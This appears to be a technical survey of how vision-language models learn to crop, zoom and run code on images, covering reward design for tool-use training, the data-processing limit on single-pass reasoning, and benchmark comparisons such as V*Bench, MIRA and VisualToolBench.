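In *MM-REACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) let the language model react to tool results. They connected ChatGPT, which at the time read only text, to a set of computer vision models. ChatGPT received each image as a file name. In each round, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes it, the prompt told ChatGPT to explain why it needed a tool and then request it with an agreed watchword, for example by starting a sentence with "Assistant". A program then extracted the tool's name and the file path from that sentence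 and ran the tool. The vision models described the image in words and coordinates, so ChatGPT reasoned only over text.

V\* (2023) focused on finding small details in large, crowded images. A language model used its general knowledge to guide a visual search, and a vision-language model used the results to answer the question. The paper also introduced V\*Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images that became a standard test for later tool-using models.

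In *Visual Sketchpad* (2024), the observations themselves could be images. A vision-language model planned a sketch, wrote a program to draw it and used the finished sketch in its next stretch of reasoning. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) writes out how the set of images grows:

I' = G(I, o_i)

I = I ∪ I'

The program G runs the visual operation o_i, and I' contains the images it produces. The next step can use these images and all the earlier ones.

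In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate images within their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) emphasised that they did this without separate specialised models. In one of its recorded examples, a user asks what is written in a notebook. The model loads the photograph, detects that the writing is upside down, rotates the image and crops the part with the text.

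The announcement also listed weaknesses. The models sometimes made unnecessary tool calls, could misread an image even after making the right tool call, and could take different steps on different attempts, some of which led to wrong answers. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

### Training a model to use tools

Visual Sketchpad relied on prompting, but prompts alone work poorly with smaller models, which have seen few examples of tool use. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with reinforcement learning to use tools and to judge when to use them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images*. OpenAI did not publish the full method, so the detailed accounts come from researchers who tried to reproduce the behaviour in open models, mostly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their results show how the training works but are weak evidence of how well the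 strongest models of late 2026 use tools.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, imitation, the model learns to reproduce recorded traces of tool use token by token. The traces include observations, but the model isn't trained to predict those tokens because a tool will produce them when the model is in use.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. The model attempts each question several times, and the training compares the attempts with one another. In a common method called GRPO, the advantage of attempt j is

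A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / sd(R)

R_j is the reward for attempt j, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same question. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, including when and where to zoom, and makes the choices in the other attempts less likely.

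This reward alone often teaches a model not to use tools. Early in training, the model reasons well in text but uses tools poorly, so its attempts with tool calls fail more often. Many training questions also don't require a tool. The model therefore calls tools less, gets less practice and never learns how they could help.

#### DeepEyes: a bonus for successful tool use

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, skipped the imitation stage. They described a zoom tool in the prompt and started reinforcement learning straight away, with up to six zooms per question. In early attempts, the model seldom zoomed and often chose the wrong region when it did. They therefore changed the reward:

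R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

R_acc rewards a correct answer, and R_format penalises a badly formatted response. R_tool is a bonus for zooming at least once. The indicator 1[R_acc > 0] is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the model earns the bonus only for correct answers.

Without a bonus for zooming, the model soon stopped zooming. With a bonus for any zoom, whether or not the answer was right, it kept zooming a little, but its use of zoom did not grow. On HR-Bench-4K, a benchmark of small objects in very large images, the model scored 53.4% without a bonus, 72.1% with the unconditional bonus and 75.1% with a bonus given only when the answer was right. This last bonus does not depend on whether the crop contributed to the answer, so a model that can answer correctly without zooming can still get it by cropping any part of the image.

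Zheng and colleagues also removed training questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong. GRPO learns little from these questions because it relies on differences in reward between attempts, and every attempt at them tends to get the same reward. Among the questions about fine detail, they kept only those that the model could answer when given the correct region, so a well-placed zoom was likely to lead to a correct answer from the start of training.

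In roughly the first 20 of 80 training steps, the model zoomed more and more often, but its boxes overlapped little with the correct regions. From then until about step 45, it zoomed very often and its boxes improved. After that, it zoomed less often but kept its accuracy. It could also use a tool it had not been trained with. When the prompt offered a rotation tool, accuracy on randomly rotated images of text rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

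A model can learn to use a tool without depending on it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reran the DeepEyes training with the released code, and the resulting model's scores with and without the tool differed by at most about 2 points on each of three benchmarks.

#### Pixel Reasoner: a reward for curiosity

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the survey's) kept the imitation stage, using 7,500 traces. Of these, 5,500 included visual operations, either zooming in on an image or selecting a frame from a video. The other 2,000 used only text, to teach the model that some questions don't need a tool.

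They first tried copying complete traces from GPT-4o, but it sometimes zoomed in on the wrong place and still answered correctly from its own reasoning. Such traces would have taught the model to ignore what the tool returned. Instead, they built each trace from a template that describes the whole image, zooms in on a known correct region, analyses the detail and answers. In some traces, they first inserted a mistake, such as selecting an irrelevant video frame, so that the model would learn to recover. Training ignored the tokens of the mistaken call so that the model would not learn to make that mistake.

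Imitation alone was not enough. After this stage, the model scored lower than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of four benchmarks. When ordinary reinforcement learning followed, the share of attempts that used a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 steps. To prevent this, the researchers added a curiosity bonus and a penalty for too many operations:

R' = R + α · max(H − u, 0) · 1[tool used] + β · min(N − n, 0)

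R is the reward for a correct answer, and u is the share of attempts at the question that use a visual operation. H is the target for that share, n is the number of operations in the attempt, and N is the most it can make without a penalty. α and β set the sizes of the bonus and the penalty. If H were 30% and 10% of attempts used a visual operation, each of those attempts would earn a bonus of 0.2α. The bonus disappears once the share reaches the target.

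Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one also rewards attempts that end in a wrong answer, which gives the model time to practise. The share of attempts with visual operations fell for about 50 steps, then stayed level for about 150 more while the bonus kept the model trying them. The model began to benefit from the operations only after that, and the share rose to about 80%.

A version of the model trained without the inserted mistakes made more and more failed calls during reinforcement learning. It still answered some of the questions correctly from text alone, so it received the curiosity bonus for calls whose results it did not use.

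#### Mini-o3: short training, long searches

Lai and colleagues wanted a model that could search by trial and error over many rounds. They found that DeepEyes made only about one tool call per question on HR-Bench-4K. When they tried reinforcement learning without imitation, as in DeepEyes, they also got short responses with few rounds. The two results are compatible, since a model may discover a single useful zoom by itself but is unlikely to find a long, organised search by chance.

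For the imitation stage, they wrote six example traces by hand and prompted an existing vision-language model to solve new questions in the same style. They kept the attempts that reached a correct answer, about 6,000 of them. They also built a set of 4,000 training questions about small targets in large images full of similar-looking objects, where the first zoom often misses the target.

Long searches made the reinforcement learning stage expensive, so the researchers allowed only six turns per attempt, where a turn is one stretch of reasoning followed by a call or an answer. At the start of training, more than 20% of attempts ran out of turns or context before giving an answer. Ordinary GRPO gives these a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer, which teaches the model to answer early. Lai and colleagues instead multiplied each advantage by a mask:

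A'_j = M_j · A_j

M_j is 1 if attempt j finished and 0 if it ran out, so an unfinished attempt has no effect on the model. In the earlier example with 16 attempts, this changes an unfinished attempt's advantage from −0.6 to 0.

When Lai and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time, accuracy on their hardest questions fell each time:

| Training | Accuracy on the hardest questions | Average turns in correct answers |
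|---|---|---|
| All parts | 44.4% | 5.5 |
| Without the difficult training questions | 35.8% | 4.8 |
| Without the mask | 32.2% | 3.0 |
| Without imitation | 25.4% | 1.0 |

The model could continue well beyond the six turns used in training. Its accuracy on these questions kept rising as the turn limit increased from 4 to 32. About 14% of its correct answers took eight turns or more, compared with about 1% without the mask. Just over half of its correct answers still took fewer than four turns.

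The context grows with each round, so higher image resolution leaves room for fewer rounds. At the original limit of 12 million pixels per image, few rounds fit in the 32,000-token context, and the trained model averaged one turn and scored 36.1% on the hardest questions. Lowering the limit to 2 million pixels raised accuracy to 48.0%, with an average of 5.6 turns in correct answers. At half a million pixels, the model took even more turns, but accuracy fell to 36.4% because it misread the images more often.

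#### Learning when a call is worthwhile

A fixed bonus can also make a model call tools when it doesn't need them. Song and colleagues made the reward for tool calls depend on how hard the question is:

d = σ(4(0.5 − μ)) − 0.2

Here μ is the share of attempts at the question that were right, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward for tool use is proportional to d, which is about 0.68 if no attempt was right and about −0.08 if every attempt was, so in the second case a tool call slightly lowers the model's reward. Code that fails to run also incurs a separate penalty.

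*Deep But Reliable* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. When its model was searching in the wrong place, it often shifted its crop slightly instead of looking elsewhere. The paper adds a penalty for heavily overlapping crops, but only when an attempt makes several calls and ends in a wrong answer, so correct attempts lose no reward for checking the same place twice.

A model can also stop using a tool with further training. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with the finished Mini-o3 model and continued reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions about positions in three-dimensional space. The share of attempts that used the zoom fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. When they banned the tool throughout training, the model reached 58.1%. They suggest that early zooming helps the model learn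 even though it later stops using the tool, but a difference of 1.1 points between two training runs is weak evidence for this.

Kim and colleagues also tried the bonuses from DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. These kept the model zooming but barely improved its accuracy. A reward for varied attempts worked best, although zooming still declined.

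## What can tool rounds add that a single reasoning pass cannot?

Researchers who build tool-using models often argue that a single reasoning pass has a limit that more reasoning cannot remove. Song and colleagues argue that without new observations in its context, a model has difficulty focusing on the picture several times or checking its conclusions against it. Su and colleagues attribute the limit to encoding the image only once.

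Neither paper lists the steps of the argument, but it comes to this:

1. The encoder processes the image once, at limited resolution, and the model reasons from the resulting image tokens.
2. The text that the model writes afterwards cannot contain more information about the image than those tokens do.
3. A tool can return evidence that the tokens lack, and the model can choose what to request in the light of what it has already found.

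If all three premises hold, a model with tools can answer some questions that it could not answer in a single pass of any length. Premise 2 follows from a theorem, while premises 1 and 3 depend on the system's image settings and on the tool.

### Why writing cannot restore lost detail

The theorem is the data-processing inequality, from information theory. Let X be the original photograph, Z the image tokens and T the rationale. In a single reasoning pass, the model writes T from Z and has no access to X. Then

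I(X; T) ≤ I(X; Z)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The rationale can therefore contain at most as much information about the photograph as the image tokens do. Similarly, if a photocopier has turned a phone number into a grey smudge, studying the copy for longer will not recover the digits.

The reader might know the number from somewhere else, and a model might have learned it in training. A blurred red octagon beside a road almost certainly reads "STOP", so a model trained on many road signs can answer correctly without making out a single letter. The inequality limits only what this picture can add to the information in the question and the model's training.

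Chain-of-thought prompting can still help considerably within the limit set by the inequality. Two labelled angles in a triangle determine the third, but a model may still need to write down the subtraction to get it right. The rationale puts information the model already has into a form it can use, without adding any about the diagram. Most questions also need far less information than a thousand image tokens can hold. The limit matters only when the encoding has lost the detail the question asks about.

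Su and colleagues add that words convey less than pictures, a mismatch they call the semantic gap. In a single pass, however, the image tokens stay in the context. Detail lost in the text therefore does harm mainly when the model bases its answer on the text instead of the image, as happened in the open models Zhang tested.

*Position* (2025), which equates reasoning after perception with reasoning without vision, extends this complaint to tools. A model can direct elaborate visual operations but still does the critical reasoning in text, so the paper compares it to a blind poet with a better pen. The comparison fits a tool that returns a number or a caption. It fits a crop less well, because the encoder turns the crop into image tokens that the model can attend to while it writes.

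### What one crop recovers

Suppose a photograph measures 3840 × 2160 pixels and a model uses one image token for each square of 28 × 28 pixels. At full size, the photograph needs

(3840 × 2160) / (28 × 28) ≈ 10,580 tokens

Now suppose the system allows at most 1,280 tokens per image. The number of tokens is proportional to the area, so the system has to multiply the width and height by √(1,280 / 10,580) ≈ 0.35, which shrinks the photograph to about 1,336 × 751 pixels. Letters that were 20 pixels high are now about 7 pixels high, a quarter of the height of one token's square, and a model probably can't read them.

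A crop of 640 × 360 pixels from the original photograph takes only about 294 tokens at full size, and its letters are still 20 pixels high. The photograph divides into exactly 36 such crops.

| What the model receives | Image tokens | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph at full size | 10,580 | 20 pixels |
| The whole photograph under the cap | 1,280 | 7 pixels |
| The shrunken photograph and one crop | 1,574 | 20 pixels inside the crop |
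| The shrunken photograph and all 36 crops | about 11,860 | 20 pixels everywhere |

One well-placed crop gives the model the letters it needs for about 15% of the tokens that the full-size photograph would take. Viewing every part of the photograph in crops would take more tokens than encoding it at full size. The saving disappears at about 32 crops and depends entirely on choosing where to crop, so premise 3 includes the model's ability to make that choice.

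Whether a model can crop to a detail right away or has to search for it depends on what is still visible after the image is shrunk. A shop sign 300 pixels wide is still about 105 pixels wide after shrinking, so the model can see that there is a sign and crop to it. An isolated serial number on a large machine may not be visible at all, so the model would have to search for it.

Tool rounds let a model build on earlier crops. The zoom tool in *Learning Where to Look* (2026) keeps the original image and every earlier crop in a numbered list, and the model can crop any of them. The model gives the corners of each crop on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One step on that scale is almost 4 pixels across the whole photograph but less than 1 pixel across a 640-pixel crop, so the model can aim a second crop more precisely than the first.

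How much a crop adds depends on the system. At its default setting, GPT-6 Astra encodes a photograph of this size without shrinking it, so a crop at the same scale gives the model no new pixels. Claude models since 4.7 reduce the width to 2,576 pixels, which leaves the letters about 13 pixels high, and a crop restores the lost detail. No setting removes the limit for very large images. A satellite picture of 20,000 × 20,000 pixels would need about 510,000 tokens at one token per 28 × 28 pixels.

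Cropping also has a geometric limit. A rectangular crop around one of two overlapping objects contains part of the other, and enlarging both does not separate them. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) predicted that tools for cropping and rotating would help only where a crop can isolate one object from the others, and found that tool use did not significantly improve accuracy when objects overlapped.

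### Four gains that the argument runs together

A single pass lacks some kinds of evidence covered by Premise 3 in principle, because neither the image tokens nor the model's training contains the information. It lacks others only in practice, because the model fails to use information that is there.

| Gain from a tool | Example | Does a single pass lack it in principle? | Does it lack it in practice? |
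|---|---|---|---|
| Finer pixels | Small print in a photograph that the system has shrunk | Yes, if shrinking or encoding removed the detail | Sometimes, even when the detail survives |
| Exact computation | The sum of 40 legible prices on a receipt | No, the prices determine the sum | Often, because long calculations invite slips |
| Drawn intermediate images | An extra line in a geometry diagram | No, the original diagram determines the new one | Often, when words describe the picture badly |
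| Outside facts | Today's price of a product in a photograph | Yes, if the model did not learn the fact in training | Yes |

A single tool call can provide more than one of these. A program that measures the bars of a chart in the original photograph does exact arithmetic, and it may also use pixels that the model never received. If the model had read the bar heights correctly from its own image tokens, the program would have added only the arithmetic.

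Wei, He and colleagues (2026; not the team that introduced chain-of-thought prompting) propose a similar test in *Zooming without Zooming*. They argue that tools are most valuable when the information gained from an action is unpredictable. Web search passes because neither the picture nor the model determines what the search will return. They class zooming, flipping, rotating, removing noise, detecting objects, estimating depth and drawing as neutral because these mostly make existing evidence easier to use. They make an exception for zooming when the system has shrunk the image, as in the worked example above.

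Their list of neutral actions is a little too long. A depth estimator works only from the picture, but its developers may have trained it on distance measurements the vision-language model never learned from. In that case, its output contains knowledge the model lacks, although a better-trained model might not need it. The test also doesn't measure difficulty. A drawing can be entirely predictable from the picture and still be too hard for a particular model to work out without a tool.

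### Drawn images and the MIRA benchmark

Su and colleagues use geometry to explain why drawing might help. Once a model has drawn an extra line and received the new diagram, it can see a right angle or a pair of matching triangles that it would otherwise have to deduce.

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRA, a benchmark for measuring this effect. It has 546 problems of 20 types, covering geometry, physics, spatial puzzles and sequences of changes such as a die rolling along a path. Graduate-level researchers wrote some of the problems, and programs generated others. The benchmark also includes 936 intermediate images of the kind a person might sketch on the way to the answer.

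Each model answered the problems directly, after reasoning in text, and with the prepared images and a prompt to reason from them. No model in the first version of the study scored above 20% when it answered directly. GPT-5 scored 16.5% directly, 17.2% with text reasoning and 25.9% with the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.9%, 13.8% and 18.9% in the same three conditions. On average, the images raised scores from 12.2% to 16.3%, a gain of about 4 percentage points, which Zhou and colleagues report as a relative gain of 33.7%.

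The average conceals very large differences between types of problem. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* gives scores for each type. These are the results, in percent, for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025:

| Problem | Direct answer | Text reasoning | With prepared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pocket a billiard ball will enter | 23.8 | 9.5 | 100.0 |
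| Which face of a die is on top after it rolls along a path | 26.9 | 34.6 | 100.0 |
| Which two shapes overlap most | 40.0 | 43.3 | 96.7 |
| What time it will be, from a clock in a mirror | 23.3 | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| How many dots lie where two outlines overlap | 46.7 | 26.7 | 38.7 |
| Which paper airplane results from the folds | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| How many cubes are in a stack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

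Each type has only about 20 to 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The gains in the first three rows are far too large to be chance. The images did not help on the cube problems, which shows that a model can fail to use a helpful drawing.

MIRA measures how much a correct drawing helps a model, and the people who prepared the images already knew the solutions. If a drawing traces the billiard ball's path, the model only has to see where the line ends. In a tool loop, the model would have to write the program that draws the path. That program would need the positions of the ball and the cushions and the angle of every bounce, so it could print the number of the pocket directly, and the drawing would add almost nothing to the computation.

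The mirrored clock is a fairer test of what a tool could add, because the model can flip the picture with one line of code without knowing the time. If the prepared image shows the clock the right way round, a tool could provide the same help.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem about dots and outlines. With only the original picture, GPT-5 tried to work out the two outlines in words and failed, but it counted four dots correctly once it also received a picture with the outlines drawn in. This example is not typical, since across all problems of this type GPT-5 scored 16.7% without the drawings and 20.0% with them, and GPT-5.2 did worse with them.

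The researchers also tried to get the same benefit from text by writing a separate prompt for each of the 20 types. For billiards, for example, they told the model to reflect the table at each cushion so that the ball's path becomes a straight line. These prompts raised the closed models' average by 1.4 points over a general prompt, while the images raised it by 4.7 points over direct answering. Zhou and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot capture some of the steps. The comparison does not quite support this, because the prompts only explained a method, while the images showed it already applied.

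### Could the model just see the whole image at full resolution?

If cropping helps because the system has shrunk the image, the simplest alternative is to stop shrinking it. Premise 1 would then be false for most ordinary photographs, and cropping them would add no pixels. But the model would have to process many more tokens for every image, even when no small details matter.

A model given a full-resolution image may still fail to use its fine detail. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Once Is Enough* that this detail often survives encoding and becomes useful in the language model's middle layers, but then gets lost among thousands of irrelevant tokens before the model answers.

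Researchers removed image tokens at different layers while models answered questions from V\*Bench, which concerns small objects in large pictures. Keeping only the tokens inside the correct region gave better results at most layers than keeping the same number of random tokens, and at some layers it even gave better results than keeping the whole image. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept everything except the correct region, so that region's tokens must have contained evidence that the models needed and could not get from the rest of the picture.

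Removing the surroundings entirely was also harmful. Hiding part of the background raised accuracy, but hiding most of it lowered accuracy. Questions often concern an object's position or its relation to something else, and a tight crop around the object would also remove that information.

Their method, Thinking-Once, puts these findings to use without any training. At a middle layer, it measures how much attention each image token receives from each object named in the question and from the question as a whole. For each of these, it keeps the smallest set S of image tokens that satisfies

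Σ p(i) ≥ ρ, summed over the tokens i in S

Here p(i) is token i's share of the attention to the image, and ρ is a threshold. The method condenses the unselected tokens into a coarse summary of the background, and the later layers use the selected tokens and this summary. The encoder still processes the image only once.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method raised the average score on V\*Bench and two benchmarks of very large images from 72.5 to 79.1. Across five models, the gain was about 3 points on each benchmark. A single pass can therefore provide part of the benefit of cropping, because cropping also removes distractions. Mao and colleagues state that their method cannot recover anything the encoder has removed, and regard it as a complement to cropping.

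Even when the system has not shrunk the image, an enlarged crop may recover some detail that the first encoding lost. The crop contains no new pixels, but it spreads each letter over more image tokens. The encoder compresses each small square into a fixed number of values, so it may preserve strokes that it blurred together the first time. The crop may also direct the model's attention to the right place.

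### Could training replace the zoom?

Wei and colleagues tried to teach a model to find small details in the full image without any tool. They used zooming only to produce the training data:

1. A program finds objects in a picture and crops regions that cover less than about a tenth of it.
2. A strong model writes questions that someone could answer from the crop alone, about small text or subtle colours, for example.
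3. Strong models answer each question several times from the crop, and the question stays in the dataset only if the answers largely agree.
4. The question goes back to the full picture, with a box drawn around the region so that it is clear what the question refers to.
5. A small model learns by reinforcement learning to answer from the full picture.

The model no longer has the box at test time. The researchers hoped that training with the box would teach the model to connect a question with the right region, and that the skill would remain without it. In the version based on Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of question-related attention on the correct region rose only from 17.4% to 21.6%.

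To measure the result, Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions that a model can answer from either the full picture or the correct crop. They call the difference between the two scores the zooming gap. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | From the full picture | From the correct crop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after the training | 58.1 | 73.4 |
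| GPT-5.1 | 47.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 78.3 |

Training reduced the gap between accuracy on full pictures and accuracy on correct crops from 25.2 points to 15.3. Accuracy rose 20 points on full pictures and about 10 on crops, so the model had become better at recognizing things in general as well as at finding them. With a gap of 15.3 points remaining, a correct crop would still have helped the trained model considerably. Some kinds of question were hard even with the correct crop. Accuracy on counting questions, for example, averaged only 55.9% across the eight models in the study.

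On four other benchmarks of fine detail, the original Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.5% in a single pass and 79.1% with a zoom tool. The trained model averaged 81.9% in a single pass and ran about ten times faster than the tool-using systems. Training can therefore help more than adding a tool. Wei and colleagues' comparison leaves open whether a tool would also help the trained model, because the model they tested with a tool had no extra training.

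They also switched off the tools of two models trained to use them. On average, DeepEyes fell from 74.4% to 72.4% and Thyme from 74.0% to 73.4%. These small losses suggest that much of what tool training teaches is better perception. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates that improvement from the effect of the tool itself. Models also may not always use the images that tools return. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that these images often have no causal effect on the answer. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a line of placeholder text and largely preserved accuracy on current benchmarks.

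None of this training can make a shrunken image legible. Wei and colleagues encoded their training pictures at full resolution, so their method teaches a model to find details that are already in its input. In the worked example, a model trained this way would still receive letters 7 pixels high.

### Could the model carry out the operation internally?

A tool call takes time because a program has to run and the encoder has to process each new image. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to imagine the result of an operation instead. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare this to how people manipulate pictures in their minds. They argue that a model that renders actual images needs heavy training in image generation, which often weakens its reasoning.

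Their alternative uses latent tokens. Normally, a model turns its internal state into a word at each step and reads that word back as its next input. In latent reasoning, it feeds the internal state back in directly, which could in theory preserve visual information that is hard to put into words.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, compared the latent tokens that three models produced for different inputs. Two general-purpose models answered questions from a varied set of 100, while Mirage, a model trained for specific tasks, solved planning puzzles from its own dataset. Each model's tokens were very similar from one question to the next and grew more alike as the reasoning went on. In the two general-purpose models, the tokens were similar even across different kinds of task.

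Li and colleagues next replaced every latent token in one of the models, Monet, with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V\*Bench and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks, whereas it should have dropped sharply if the tokens had carried evidence about the picture. They then wrote 30 new questions about the regions that the latent tokens were supposed to describe. Monet answered 76.7% correctly when given the original picture, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than a model that guessed from the text of the question.

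The researchers conclude that the latent tokens worked more like placeholders than mental images. They tested only a few methods, so better training might still produce latent tokens that carry visual content.

Text descriptions worked better than intermediate images in a direct comparison. Li and colleagues replaced each intermediate image in Monet's training data with a description of what it changed or revealed, such as an enlarged region. A model trained on these descriptions beat Monet by 4.0% on a benchmark of 8K images and by 4.9% on one of real-world scenes. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) also trains a model on visual reasoning and drops the intermediate images at test time. It reports that inserted images can increasingly interfere with the written reasoning as the reasoning gets longer.

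Su and colleagues describe a more ambitious form of imagination. To judge whether a robot arm can pick up an apple without knocking over a glass, a model could generate a picture of the attempt and look for a collision. They think the model can use the coherence of the physical world to check its plan this way. But the picture would come from the model's training, not from a camera, so it could easily show the gripper missing a glass that the real gripper would hit. Su and colleagues recommend simpler methods where they exist. For example, they say a model should measure a doorway to find out whether a sofa will fit through it, instead of simulating the move.

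*Beyond the Eye* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BEE, a model that performs the zoom internally. BEE first determines whether it needs a visual operation. If so, it writes a marker and then predicts visual tokens that represent the result, such as the contents of a crop, without running any program. During training, it learns to match tokens that a separate network has extracted in advance. After the first stage of training, BEE still used these imagined tools when it could have answered without them, so the researchers added a penalty for unhelpful use. On 8K images, BEE took up to 86.2% less time than DeepEyes.

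An imagined crop still cannot contain more information about the photograph than the image tokens the model started with. If the system has encoded the photograph at full resolution, BEE's prediction may bring out a detail that the model would otherwise miss among thousands of tokens. But if the system has reduced a serial number to a smudge 7 pixels high, the model can still predict a sharp crop, but it will be guessing the digits.

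## How much accuracy do tool rounds add, and at what cost?

Cropping can restore detail that a single reasoning pass lacks. The direct way to measure how this affects answers is to compare one model's accuracy on the same questions with and without tools. Many reported gains instead compare the same model before and after tool training, so they include any other effects of the training.

### Small details in large pictures

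Researchers mostly test zooming on three benchmarks. V\*Bench has 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, some about an attribute such as colour and some about relative position. HR-Bench has 200 questions about 4K images and 200 about 8K images, and asks each one with the answer options in four different orders. VisualProbe, from Lai and colleagues, has 500 test questions of the kind that Mini-o3 trained on, at three levels of difficulty. Its targets are often harder to locate than those in the other two benchmarks.

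In late 2025, small open models trained to zoom beat much larger commercial models on these tests. *Deep But Reliable* (Yang et al.) reported that its 9-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% on V\*Bench, 83.1% on HR-Bench and 53.4% on VisualProbe, compared with 74.3%, 73.3% and 33.6% for GPT-5 and 81.7%, 64.3% and 39.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models several times. The small model scored 12 to 22 points higher than its base model, but that gain combines the effects of new training data, reinforcement learning and the zoom tool.

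*R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) makes the cleaner comparison. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions with and without a zoom tool, before any further training. The model's developers had already trained it to zoom. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 74.9 | 84.3 | +9.4 | 0.90 |
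| HR-Bench, 4K | 73.5 | 81.4 | +7.9 | 1.43 |
| HR-Bench, 8K | 70.5 | 76.4 | +5.9 | 1.50 |
| VisualProbe | 27.2 | 38.6 | +11.5 | 1.52 |
| ZoomBench | 38.2 | 51.0 | +12.8 | 1.15 |
| MMStar | 66.3 | 64.1 | −2.1 | 0.75 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 49.6 | 47.4 | −2.2 | 0.93 |

The zoom tool added 6 to 13 points on the five tests of fine detail. On the last two benchmarks, which cover a broader mix of questions, the model still called the tool often and did slightly worse.

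Zhao and colleagues then ran the model several times on each question, with and without tools, to see which questions tools helped with. Tools clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark. The model reliably answered more than 60% of the V\*Bench and HR-Bench questions with or without tools, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence of how well a model uses tools. On VisualProbe, the model usually got 54.6% of the questions wrong even with tools.

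These labels depend partly on the model that produced them. Repeating the sorting with Mini-o3 shifted the proportions, but questions that benefited from tools remained a minority on every benchmark.

### Tests designed to need tools

If most questions in a benchmark don't need a tool, the average gain will be small even if the tool helps a lot on the rest. Some researchers have therefore written questions that should be very hard to answer without a tool.

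Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *TIR-Bench*, collected 1,215 questions in 13 tasks that call for rotating, brightening, measuring or drawing on an image as well as cropping it. They tested OpenAI's o3 with and without a tool for running Python code. Its accuracy rose from 26.9% to 46.0%, but the gain varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | o3 without tools | o3 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd characters in a field of near-identical ones | 4.0 | 64.0 |
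| Read text in a rotated image | 8.3 | 53.3 |
| Work out how far an image has turned | 33.3 | 77.3 |
| Solve a geometry problem that needs extra lines | 24.2 | 50.0 |
| Find a small target in a large image | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| Reassemble a jigsaw | 10.8 | 16.4 |
| Read an instrument dial | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Estimate an object's share of the picture | 34.2 | 31.7 |

The largest gains came where a short program can handle most of the task, for example by comparing characters pixel by pixel or turning a page upright. Accuracy at finding a small target, the task closest to V\*Bench, rose 10 points. Li and colleagues attribute the loss in the last row to o3 having no segmentation model to outline the object, though it could write code. The loss is only three questions out of 120, so it may be noise.

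Code also let o3 keep working on problems it could not solve by looking at the image. In one recorded jigsaw, it spent nearly 55 rounds trying to match pieces by sight, without success. It then compared the edges of pieces, which also failed, and finally wrote a search program that found the solution after more than 36,000 attempts.

The annotators wrote or chose many of these questions because they believed a model would need to manipulate the image, so the 19-point gain doesn't measure how much tools help on an ordinary mix of visual questions. The gain also doesn't come from new images alone. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports a similar comparison with o3 and points out that the tool setting adds image manipulation, exact calculation and more computation before answering, all at once.

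*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) describes VisualToolBench, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale with 1,204 open-ended tasks in science, medicine, finance, sport and general topics. One task is to work out a bus departure from a complicated timetable. The model has six tools, including image processing, a calculator and web search, and may make up to 20 tool calls. Another model grades the response against a checklist, and the response passes only if it meets every critical item.

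When *VisualToolBench (VTB)* launched in October 2025, the best model, GPT-5 with thinking, passed 18.68% of the tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 now leads Scale Labs' VTB leaderboard with 44.77%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 28.97% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27.52%. The leaderboard lists no GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable model, so its top score probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The early scores were low partly because the benchmark included only tasks that at least two of three leading models had failed.

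Scale also tested two of the launch models without tools. By the company's own figures, GPT-5's performance fell by 11% to 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%, so the tools helped only GPT-5. Scale does not specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. GPT-5 passes about 17% of tasks with tools, so its pass rate would have fallen to about 15% if the change is relative, or to about 5% if it is in percentage points.

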